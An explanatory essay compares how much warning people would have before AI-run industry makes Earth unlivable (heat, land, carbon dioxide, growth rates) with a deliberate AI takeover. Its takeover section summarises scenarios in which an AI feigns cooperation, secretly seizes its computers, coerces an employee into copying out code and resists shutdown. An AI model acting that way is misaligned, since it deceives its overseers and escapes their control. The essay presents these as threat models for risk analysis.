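# Warning time before AI-driven industry displaces humans, compared with a deliberate AI takeover

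## What is the difference between being displaced and being overthrown?

Humans could lose their place on Earth to artificial intelligence (AI) in two very different ways. In a *deliberate takeover*, AI systems seize power from humans on purpose, by force, deception or both. In *side-effect displacement*, industry run by AI grows until it makes the planet unlivable for humans by heating it, poisoning it or covering the land that feeds people, although nobody aims to harm or remove them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most of the work on extreme risks from AI.

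Researchers divide these risks in different ways. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates "decisive" risks, which are abrupt large-scale events, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms add up until they pass a critical threshold. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems themselves undermine human control, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places loss-of-control scenarios on a range from accidental to intentional.

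Displacement differs from a takeover in being unintended, but it could still happen quickly. If machines could build more machines without human labour, physical production might grow very fast (an *industrial explosion*), and its side effects would grow with it.

Displacement also doesn't require AI systems to rule anybody. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that AI could take this ability away through disruption alone, without gaining control itself. People who can no longer feed themselves have lost control in this sense, even if human governments remain in office. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sorts the possible losses into domination (AI systems wield illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people lose the capacity to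 get food, shelter and the other necessities of a decent life) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation). A takeover could bring all three. Incapacitation is enough for displacement, though the most explicit version of the displacement story also includes a good deal of disenfranchisement.

### How displacement could happen

That version comes from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Critch, who works on AI safety at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician in Toronto. The paper is written for people who ask how AI might cause human extinction. It describes five scenarios of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, as possibilities to avoid, not forecasts. The dates mainly show the order of events.

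In the unintentional scenario, language models routinely handle business correspondence by 2026, and customers who reach a human ask for a machine instead. Humanoid robots follow in 2027 as general assistants, eventually making up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. People enjoy their company and befriend them. By 2028 or 2029 the public is widely debating whether robots are sentient and deserve moral rights, and more and more jurisdictions grant them legal rights. AI systems also enter politics, first as advisers to politicians who all but promise to follow their advice, and later as office-holders. Parts of the economy measurably improve.

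In 2030 fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon outdo humans at almost every remaining job, and so become the world's main producers. They also become its main consumers, and the rest of the story depends on this. Once robots do most of the buying, firms can prosper by serving them, stock indices stop tracking human prosperity, and humans become a minority of customers and voters.

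Then, in region after region, land is converted from farming because it earns more under solar panels and machine infrastructure than under crops. Food supplies dwindle, and fewer and fewer people can afford to eat. In some places, pollution that is toxic to humans also rises, since it doesn't harm machines. People protest, but they lack the money and votes to change anything. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years of the worldwide abandonment of farming, most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

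Most of the deaths in this example come from hunger caused by competition for land, so the example holds even though the killing of the protesters is deliberate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, making these basics unaffordable for people even as the economy as a whole produces more every year. They call this absolute disempowerment. In the milder, relative kind, humans stay well off through investments or state payments but have less and less influence over what the economy does. Growth figures would look very good throughout that milder stage, so the usual economic indicators may give little warning.

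Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds such gradual scenarios implausible because societies in them slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition and every feedback loop makes matters worse. Jedlička aims this criticism at Kasirzadeh and at Kulveit and colleagues, but it also applies to Critch and Tsimerman's story, where humans protest only after they have lost the means to win. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that companies that gain from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on influencing both law and public opinion, so people's means of resisting weaken together.

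Jedlička seems right that there would be a fight, and even expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to set off upheaval, which would give people an earlier start. But people could still lose, and it is an open question whether opposition would form early enough, while they still had some leverage.

### How a takeover could happen

The case for worrying about takeover begins with developers' reasons to build AI systems that choose actions to promote some goal. Money, computing power and political influence help with almost any goal. Bales sets out the argument that many such systems might therefore seek power, and might get it if they were more capable than humans, very numerous and already at work inside economies and armies. Bales's own guess, however, is that AI will not seek power insatiably. The argument does not require AI to hate humans. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How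 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system could resist being switched off just because its objective scores an interrupted task lower than a finished one.

In a deliberate takeover scenario, a company trains an AI system whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended. The system behaves cooperatively for as long as people could easily stop it. It secretly gains control of the computers it runs on and whatever else it will need, and acts openly only when resistance is unlikely to succeed. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a detailed story of this type, in which the system pretends to cooperate while automating its developer's research. Clymer calls the story a worst nightmare and explicitly says it is not a prediction.

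Critch and Tsimerman include a takeover among their five scenarios. An AI system that runs a social media feed obtains a fleet of robots, supposedly for entertainment, and uses one of them to bribe and frighten an employee of another company into copying out the code of a more general system. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A war follows, and the humans who accept the systems' rule defeat those who do not.

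After the takeover, the AI systems build a robot economy that doesn't need humans, then harvest living things, including people, for building materials and fuel. A takeover may therefore have much the same physical result as displacement, with machine industry replacing the biosphere, but the two differ in purpose and in what people could have foreseen.

### Measuring the time to act

*Warning time* is the time between the first sign that people could act on and the moment when action can no longer prevent serious harm. *Response time* is the time between a recognised sign and a measure that stops or reverses the growth of the harm. A speech or an unenforced law does not end the response time.

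A French riddle retold by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1989) shows how the two interact. A water lily in a pond doubles in size every day and, left alone, will cover the pond in thirty days. The owner decides not to worry until it covers half the pond. That happens on the twenty-ninth day, leaving one day to act.

*Doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. For the lily, it is one day. When something grows by a steady percentage, Meadows divides 70 by that percentage to get the doubling time. World oil consumption grew by 7% a year until the 1970s, so it doubled every ten years.

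The lily covers a quarter of the pond on day 28, an eighth on day 27 and about 3% on day 25. On day 20 it covers roughly a thousandth, and a visitor would probably not notice it.

Now suppose that the fish start to die once the lily covers more than a quarter of the pond. The owner first notices it at an eighth, and needs three days to find a boat and a cutter. The warning time is one day and the response time is three. By the time the cutting starts the lily covers the whole pond, four times the safe limit. This is *overshoot*: how far a growing activity passes a safe limit before the response takes effect. With W for warning time, R for response time and D for doubling time, and growth that stays steady, the activity reaches

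2^((R − W) / D)

times the limit whenever R is longer than W. Here that is 2², or four.

The warning time equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between first notice and the limit. Spotting the lily when it covers a sixteenth of the pond instead of an eighth therefore adds only one day of warning. Doubling the pond's area also adds only one day, because the lily needs one more doubling to cover it. Meadows makes the same point with coal, where a supply that would last 1,000 years at constant use lasts 61 years if use grows by 7% annually. Slower growth adds more warning. If the lily doubled once a week, an owner who noticed it at half the pond would have seven days' warning and could spend three of them finding the boat.

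*Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004) traces every overshoot to rapid change, a limit, and a delay or mistake in noticing or responding. The delay can come from inattention, bad data, momentum that nobody can quickly halt, or deliberate efforts to mislead. Momentum is the obvious worry with a vast industrial system, and deception is the obvious one with a takeover, because the AI systems themselves could be the source of the bad data. According to the book, many overshoots do little damage and people correct them, but collapse threatens when whatever the growth has damaged cannot regenerate, or needs centuries to do so.

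The last term is the *point of no return*, the moment after which humans can no longer change the outcome, even if the harm itself comes later. If the pond's owner lends out the only cutter on day 20 and cannot get it back until the end of the month, the fish can no longer be saved, even though leaves cover only a thousandth of the pond. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this is the date to care about. It could fall years before AI systems visibly govern anything, he argues, or stretch over several years as humans gradually lose influence. He adds in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that it may well come before world economic growth noticeably speeds up.

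A harm can therefore be easy to see and still be too late to stop. *Climate tipping points* (Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, 2019) reports that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already have begun an irreversible retreat, and that future generations may already face some ten metres of sea-level rise over thousands of years. Scientists can measure the retreat, but it may be impossible to reverse. People can still slow the sea-level rise by limiting warming, since it would take perhaps ten thousand years at 1.5°C and less than a thousand above 2°C. A plot by a single AI system might be the opposite, very hard to detect but fairly easy to stop if somebody caught it early enough. Detectability, reversibility and the available interventions need to be judged separately, because each is a poor guide to the others.

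Lenton and colleagues also supply a compact way to put the central comparison. They define urgency as the reaction time to an alert divided by the time left to intervene:

urgency = response time / warning time

If the ratio of reaction time to time left is above 1, they write, "we have lost control". They estimate that the reaction time for the climate, meaning the time to reach net zero emissions, is at least 30 years, and they suspect that the time left to prevent tipping has already shrunk towards zero.

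The ratio needs careful interpretation for AI. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important changes to AI systems with the time people need to assess and respond to each one. They warn that a slow response alone proves nothing, since existing restrictions may cover the change, or developers may hold a system back until the safeguards are ready. The same applies to factories, which someone has to approve and build, at least while humans still issue the permits.

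Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because it uses up warning time. Early action on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or even harmful, while delay leaves society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma."

For displacement, the ratio of warning time to response time depends on how many doublings separate today's industry from serious harm, how long each doubling would take, and how quickly governments can restrain a profitable industry. A takeover may produce no steady trend to track, and its warning time begins only when there is a sign that someone could distinguish from normal behaviour.

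## How much industrial growth would make the Earth unlivable for people?

Three to ten more doublings of world energy use could make the Earth unlivable for people, depending mostly on where the energy comes from. Energy is a convenient measure of industrial growth because almost every industrial process needs it, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, which averages 0.04 watts per square metre (W/m²) over the Earth's surface.

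Two sources give similar figures for current world energy use, the starting point here. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a figure for 2022 that works out at 20.5 TW. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (EJ), or 19 TW. The difference is about a tenth of a doubling. Energy use in 1800 was around a thirtieth of today's, so it has doubled only about five times over almost the whole industrial era.

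The table shows how far away several limits are. All the figures are calculated from round inputs, and a twofold error in an input usually changes the result by only about one doubling. The last column allows for climate feedbacks, which are changes in the air and on the ground that amplify warming. A kelvin (K) is the same size as a degree Celsius.

| Limit | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Doublings with feedbacks |
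|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms cover an area equal to all cropland | 8 times | 3 | 3 |
| Carbon dioxide adds 1 K, if emissions double every year | 42 times | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Solar farms cover an area equal to all ice-free land | 65 times | 6 | 6 |
| Waste heat adds 1 K | 83 times | 6.4 | about 5 |
| Waste heat adds 6 K | 510 times | 9 | about 7.5 |
| Waste heat adds 12 K | 1,060 times | 10 | about 8.5 |
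| Waste heat adds 42 K | 4,300 times | 12 | about 10.5 |
| Waste heat brings the average surface to 100°C | 10,800 times | 13.4 | about 12 |

Output can grow somewhat faster than energy use if machines become more efficient. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reports that fossil fuels supplied 86% of primary energy in 2025 and that combustion loses roughly two-thirds of the energy in them. Electric machines running on solar power could do the same work with less than half the energy, which would leave room for about one more doubling of output. Better machines would leave room for more, but each halving of the energy needed per product allows only one more doubling.

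### Waste heat

Burning coal or splitting uranium releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, and the Earth then has to radiate it into space. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko pointed this out in the 1960s. He calculated that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, the heat from human activity would rival the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Balbi and Lingam take up the problem as astrobiologists, asking how long any technological species could keep increasing its energy use on a planet like Earth.

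Their model is a simple energy balance. Sunlight arrives at S = 1,360 W/m², but the Earth intercepts it as a disc and spreads it over a sphere with four times the area, so the average is 340 W/m². The Earth reflects a share A = 0.3 (its *albedo*) and absorbs the other 238 W/m². In a stable climate it sends the same amount back out as infrared radiation. If industry adds a further flow of heat Q, the surface warms until the outgoing radiation matches the new total. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so

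(T / T0)^4 = 1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A))

where T0 is today's average surface temperature, 288 K or about 15°C. The warming is therefore

ΔT = T0 [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

Solving the formula for the extra heat gives the limits. For 6 K of warming, T / T0 is 294/288, and its fourth power is 1.086. The extra heat is therefore 8.6% of 238 W/m², or 20.5 W/m². That is about 510 times today's 0.04 W/m², or about nine doublings (2⁹ = 512).

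The model is crude and could easily be far off, so Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of waste heat in the continental United States and western Europe in 2100. For 1.2 W/m² of waste heat, the formula gives 0.36 K of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The formula underestimates the warming, but the difference is too small to matter when growth is counted in doublings. Even cutting waste heat to a tenth would allow only 3.3 more doublings.

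One more kelvin of warming would do serious damage, but it would not end human life. It would roughly double the warming that people have already caused.

The 6 K threshold comes from simulations by the ecologists Strona and Bradshaw, who modelled how the loss of one species causes the loss of others that depend on it. They found that rapid warming of about 6 K might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. People might survive such a collapse. EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, an essay from a conservation project, estimates that 5,000 to 100,000 species, at most 1% of those alive today, could maintain essential natural services. But the essay describes this as more than enough species for "a handful of humans", and eight billion people need food. The 6 K limit is better read as the end of ordinary life for most people than as human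 extinction.

Sherwood and Huber, whose 2010 work Balbi and Lingam draw on, proposed that the heat from 12 K of warming could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. During the hottest, most humid periods, sweat could no longer cool the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours. Some people might survive in cooled buildings or near the poles, but growing enough food could be hard because most farming happens outdoors.

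At around 42 K of warming, the planet would start to lose its water. The average surface temperature would be about 330 K (57°C), roughly where models predict a *moist greenhouse*, in which water vapour rises high enough to break apart and escape into space. This threshold matters for life in general, but the Earth would become unlivable for humans after much less warming.

The formula also leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Balbi and Lingam say their temperatures are probably too low for this reason, but they don't estimate by how much.

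The present climate provides a rough check on the formula. Human activity, mainly through greenhouse gases, has added about 2.7 W/m² of heating. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, estimate that the Earth has warmed by about 1.2 K and still absorbs 1.36 W/m² more heat than it loses. The warming has therefore offset only about 1.3 W/m² of the added heating, or 1.1 W/m² per kelvin, compared with 3.3 W/m² per kelvin in the formula. At the lower rate, about a third as much added heat would cause the same warming, so industry would reach every heat limit about 1.5 doublings sooner.

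In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, gave a central estimate of about 1.2 W/m² per kelvin, which leads to the same correction. Its uncertainty range allows a correction of anywhere from about one doubling to nearly three. The correction is also based on warming of only a few degrees, so it is little more than a guess for the hottest rows of the table.

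### Would industry hit its own limits first?

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that physical limits, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy of computation, are very unlikely to stop AI from causing explosive growth this century, because the economy is still so far from them. Industry could make the Earth unlivable before reaching these limits, since machines can keep producing in conditions that would kill people.

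In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) think energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. That is 10 to 13 doublings, enough to reach or pass the 12 K limit if the energy comes from fuel. They warn that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced "significantly more energy than it currently receives from the sun". This is correct, but the threshold is far too high, because waste heat equal to less than a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs is enough to warm it by 6 K.

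Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how many robots the Earth could support. If 5% of incoming sunlight powered humanoid robots as efficient as human bodies, there could be 100 trillion of them, more than 10,000 for every living person. They would use 10,000 TW, about nine doublings of today's power use. If fusion supplied that power instead of sunlight, the robots' waste heat would warm the planet by 6 K before counting climate feedbacks.

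### The "Kelvin limit"

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates how long energy demand could keep growing before waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. The paper calls this the *Kelvin limit*. The time left is t = k / r, where r is the yearly growth rate of energy demand and k is the natural logarithm of how many times demand must multiply to reach the limit. The paper calculates k as about 10. Electricity demand from AI has grown by about 15% a year over the last five years. If energy demand grew at that rate, the Earth would reach the limit in 67 years.

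The 67-year estimate has three problems as a forecast for people. One is an error in the starting temperature. The paper's formula gives a k of 10, or 14.4 doublings, only if the Earth starts at 255 K, the temperature at which it appears to radiate when seen from space. The actual surface temperature is 288 K. With that starting point, k is 9.3, or 13.4 doublings, and the time falls to 62 years.

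The growth rate causes a bigger error in the opposite direction. Nachtrieb and Smith apply AI's 15% growth rate to all the energy that humanity uses, although by their own figures AI accounted for only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. Even if AI used 1.5% of all energy, it would need 28 years at 15% growth to reach the level from which their calculation starts, so the limit would be about 90 years away.

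*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post on the paper, points out that 67 years is an upper bound on how long the Earth would stay livable, because people would die before its surface boiled. Warming would pass Balbi and Lingam's 12 K threshold more than three doublings before boiling, and their 6 K threshold more than four.

A shortage of fuel can't be relied on to stop industrial growth before the Earth becomes unlivable for people. Fusion reactors, if they became practical, could burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the deuterium in the oceans holds over twenty million times as much energy as all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium, enough to last for nearly 32 doublings at 15% growth. In their simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's land around 2100 and industry keeps growing until the deuterium runs out around 2200, because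 the model leaves out farming and climate.

### Is AI's heat already a planetary boundary?

Zhu and Zhu argue that the danger is much closer. Earth scientists have proposed nine *planetary boundaries*, limits within which humanity can operate safely, and Zhu and Zhu want to add AI and its heat as a tenth. They also calculate that 6.5 years remain before warming reaches 1.5°C. Warming the climate system by 1 K takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so the remaining 0.3 K corresponds to 1.42 × 10²³ joules, and the Earth is gaining 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.

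The arithmetic is right, but the countdown has almost nothing to do with AI's heat. Zhu and Zhu describe the whole imbalance as waste heat that has not escaped, when nearly all of it is heat from sunlight, trapped by greenhouse gases. They concede that carbon emissions are the main cause and call AI's own heat "currently a minor factor", which understates how small it is. All human energy use releases about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, under 3% of the imbalance. Even if AI used 1.5% of that energy, it would release only 0.0006 W/m², against an imbalance of 1.36 W/m². AI's heat would have to double about eleven times to match the imbalance.

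Zhu and Zhu also describe a runaway scenario in which AI's heat shortens the countdown to four or five years. Over those years, AI would have to release, on average, 11 to 23 times as much heat as all of humanity does now. That would require explosive industrial growth to start almost immediately, but they list the slow construction of power plants and factories as something that would slow AI's growth. AI can worsen global warming in the next few years, but mainly through carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply it.

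### Solar power and land

Heat from solar power works differently. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe", because they only redirect energy that is already moving through the climate. For solar this is nearly right. The Sun would have warmed the ground anyway, but panels are usually darker than what they cover, so they absorb some light that would otherwise have gone back to space. Balbi and Lingam put the extra heat at

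Qs = (S / 4) × f × (A − As)

where f is the share of the planet under panels and As is the albedo of the panels. For perfectly black panels, the extra heat is 30% of the sunlight they capture.

The saving over nuclear power or coal is limited because real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity. Each unit of electricity could therefore come with 1.5 units of extra heat, compared with about three from a typical nuclear plant. On these assumptions, solar power allows only one more doubling before industry reaches the heat limits. It probably does better in practice, because much of the Earth's reflection comes from clouds, which panels on the ground don't cover. Balbi and Lingam also cite studies in which solar farms cooled their surroundings, so the effect of covering whole regions is uncertain.

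Land is the tighter limit. Sunlight averages 340 W/m² above the atmosphere, and roughly half of it reaches the ground. Solar farms could produce roughly 10 W of electricity per square metre of land, allowing for losses in the panels and for the gaps and roads between them. Covering an area equal to the world's cropland, about 16 million square kilometres, would yield 160 TW, which is eight times present energy use, or three doublings. Covering all the ice-free land, some 130 million square kilometres, would yield 1,300 TW, or six doublings.

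If all new energy came from solar panels on cropland, most of the cropland would be lost near the end. The first doubling of energy use would take 2 million square kilometres, an eighth of the total. The second would take another 4 million and the third another 8 million, leaving 2 million for food. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, even perfectly black panels over an area the size of all cropland would warm the planet by no more than about 1 K before feedbacks, so people would run out of food long before the panels made the planet too hot.

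This is the famine in Critch and Tsimerman's story, but the panels don't physically have to go on farmland. Cropland covers about an eighth of the ice-free land, deserts get more sun, and the sea is larger than all the land combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that 2% of the ocean surface could supply 3,600 TW, using 20 billion tons of copper. That would require converting all the sunlight into power. At 10 W/m², the same area would supply about 72 TW, still more than three times what the world uses now.

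Farmland does appeal to builders because it is mostly flat, already cleared and close to roads and power lines. The number of doublings before people go hungry therefore depends as much on prices and planning law as on sunlight. Agriculture consists mostly of livestock and their feed, as EcoResilience Initiative notes, so people could also live on much less land if they ate less meat.

Industry could also move into space. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power in space could capture about a billion times as much energy as is possible on Earth. Energy that machines use in orbit takes up no farmland and need not warm the planet, but beaming that energy down to factories on Earth would heat it just as fusion would. Solar power in space would reduce the harm to Earth only if the factories moved there too, before industry on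 the ground had doubled more than a few times.

### Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels

Carbon dioxide limits fossil fuel use sooner than the heat from burning does, because it builds up in the air and keeps trapping heat long after the fuel has burned. The IPCC's central estimate in 2021 was that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by 0.45 K, so one more kelvin would take about 2.2 trillion tonnes.

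Fossil fuels now release around 38 billion tonnes a year. The energy figures support this, since 86% of 600 EJ is 516 EJ, and fossil fuels release on average some 70 to 75 million tonnes per exajoule, which gives 36 to 39 billion tonnes. If emissions grew smoothly and doubled every year, the time needed to add 1 K would be

t = log2(1 + 0.69 × 2,200 / 38) ≈ 5.4 years

The result barely depends on the inputs. Across the IPCC's range of 0.27 to 0.63 K per trillion tonnes, it varies only from 4.9 to 6.1 years. These are times until the gas is in the air, and the temperature would rise some time later.

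Unlike for waste heat or land, the number of doublings needed for carbon dioxide to cause the extra kelvin of warming depends on how fast they happen. Slow growth requires fewer doublings because carbon dioxide has more years to build up during each one. If emissions doubled every ten years, the extra kelvin would take about 23 years, or 2.3 doublings. At constant emissions, it would take 58 years and no doublings. Very fast growth requires more doublings, and waste heat also starts to matter. After 5.4 yearly doublings of all energy use, waste heat would reach 1.7 W/m², more than half of today's 2.7 W/m² from greenhouse gases.

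There is enough fossil fuel in the ground to support this growth. Nachtrieb and Smith list about 639,000 EJ of coal, oil and gas, nearly all of it coal, and producing the extra kelvin would use only a twentieth of that. But mines and wells would have to raise their output about fortyfold in little over five years, which is hard to believe even with robot miners. Solar panels or reactors would probably supply part of the growth instead. The calculation is best read as a warning about the early stage of an industrial explosion, when most power stations would still burn fossil fuels.

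### Oxygen, poisons and water

In 2021 Critch told an earlier version of the displacement story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with each other gradually uses up or destroys things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

Oxygen does not belong on that list. EcoResilience Initiative points out that the atmosphere holds enough oxygen for hundreds of thousands of years even if all production stopped, including production by plankton, which make much of the world's supply. That estimate doesn't account for factories that consume oxygen, so their effect needs a separate calculation.

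The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Burning fossil fuel consumes roughly 75 million tonnes per exajoule, or 39 billion tonnes a year at present, and at that rate the supply would last some 30,000 years. Faster growth wouldn't exhaust the oxygen either, because the fuel would run out first. Burning all the coal, oil and gas on Nachtrieb and Smith's list would remove about 4% of the oxygen, which would affect breathing about as much as climbing 350 metres. The carbon dioxide would have made the planet unbearably hot well before then. An economy running on solar or fusion power would burn hardly any oxygen.

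Toxic pollution is a more serious possibility, but it is hard to predict from doublings of energy use. Factories that use the same amount of energy can release very different amounts of poison, depending on what they make and whether they filter their emissions. Most such harm is also regional, so a few doublings of unfiltered industry could make its surroundings deadly while people elsewhere might be safe for longer. But some long-lived chemicals spread around the world, and these could cause harm far from any factory and remain after it had closed.

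Water shortages are local too, and energy can fix most of them. Desalinating seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, and people withdraw roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year. Replacing all of it with desalinated water would take around 1.6 TW, or 8% of today's energy use, not counting the energy needed to pump it inland. EcoResilience Initiative argues similarly that farmers can keep soil productive with fertiliser and irrigation, and expects people to switch to moderately more expensive alternatives whenever something runs short.

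That is a fair description of how rich societies have coped so far, but it assumes that the people who need the water can pay for it. After three more doublings of energy use, desalinating the world's entire water supply would take 1% of the energy used. The machine economy in Critch and Tsimerman's story could easily spare that much, but people would still go thirsty if they had nothing to trade for the water.

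## How fast could automated industry grow?

With today's technology, an industry that no longer needed human workers could probably double every one to two years, after a slower start lasting several years. Better technology might later cut the doubling time to months or even weeks. These are estimates of what would be physically possible if machines could do all the work of building more machines, which they can't yet do.

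### Why industry needs people

Factories can make more lathes and excavators but not more workers to run them, so beyond a certain point extra machines would stand idle. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives this as the reason Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Binder, a physicist by training, studies risks from AI at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation.

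If robots could do the workers' jobs, they could build factories that make more robots, and each round would start with more of both. Davidson and Hadshar expect the copying to happen across many factories that make parts for each other's machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

The AGI in Binder's title stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such an AI could also run robots, because some computer-based jobs already demand spatial reasoning and real-time control. Suitable hardware has existed for decades. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, but each arm needed a human operator, so the arms made sense only where a person couldn't go.

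### An estimate from robots and factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through their phones and giving them advice as they work. They guess that this would double what each worker produces, that better management would triple the output of firms, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double output again. Together, these gains would raise physical output roughly tenfold. That looks optimistic, because even well-directed workers would need far more materials and energy to produce ten times as much.

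In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. In the third, machines work at the scale of atoms (*nanotechnology*). Small things generally copy themselves faster than large ones. For example, bacteria reproduce faster than animals.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, the value added by US manufacturers was about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of it had gone into new factories, that stock would have doubled in about two years. Robots could work day and night, and AI might manage production well enough to cut the time by a further factor of two to four, to a year or less.

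The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price applies only if the factories already exist, and building new ones within months would be very expensive. Including that expense raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

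Both methods are rough. Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time at about a year in their main text but at "a few years" at the end of their appendix. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high, so even a one-year doubling time isn't far outside experience.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In most industries, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three 18 months and the last three nine months. The nine doublings then take just over five years instead of nine. They would take two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and seven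 if it doubled after every five.

Davidson and Hadshar use animal reproduction to set an upper bound on how fast industry could grow. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so the bound is a doubling time of days or weeks. Engineers might do better than evolution, which can't accept a disadvantage now in order to reproduce faster later, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes. But fruit flies don't have to build industrial machinery, so the comparison shows that complex things can copy themselves quickly, not that a whole industrial economy could.

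Davidson and Hadshar also calculate that robots would reach such speeds before the Earth ran out of energy for them. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so the number could double about 30 times before reaching the 100 trillion that the Earth might support, and the doubling time would fall to hours during that growth. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that power stations, mines and factories could hold growth back. These have much less room to improve, because so many of them already exist. World energy use would double only nine times before it could power 100 trillion robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three of those doublings, a doubling time of one year would shrink to about six weeks.

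### An estimate from the whole supply chain

Binder's method covers that equipment too. It uses *input-output tables*, in which government statisticians record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, together with records of the equipment each industry owns.

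The calculation looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything:

x = Ax + Mx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. A is what the industries use up in production, such as steel and electricity, M is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and K is the equipment they need for each unit of yearly output. The output left after A and M goes into new equipment, and g is the resulting growth rate. In a single-industry economy, $100 of machines might produce $90 of goods a year. If $20 of that went to materials and $10 to replacements, the remaining $60 would buy new machines. Growing continuously at 60% a year, the economy would double in about 14 months.

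The technical series behind Binder's article, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives results under several sets of assumptions. The table shows them as doubling times in years, and each row adds one more obstacle.

| Assumption added | Factories keep present hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mines and fuel producers need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
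| New equipment and buildings take time to enter use | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder's article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. The doubling time in the last row of the table is longer, probably because it also includes the delays and the costlier mining.

The price of robots has little effect on how fast automated industry could grow. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times the computing power, the economy would double in just over two years at present factory hours, leaving aside the other obstacles. But the computing cost is much less certain than a tenfold increase suggests, because the series relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible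 estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, its author concedes that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth severely, but doesn't expect them to stay that high for long.

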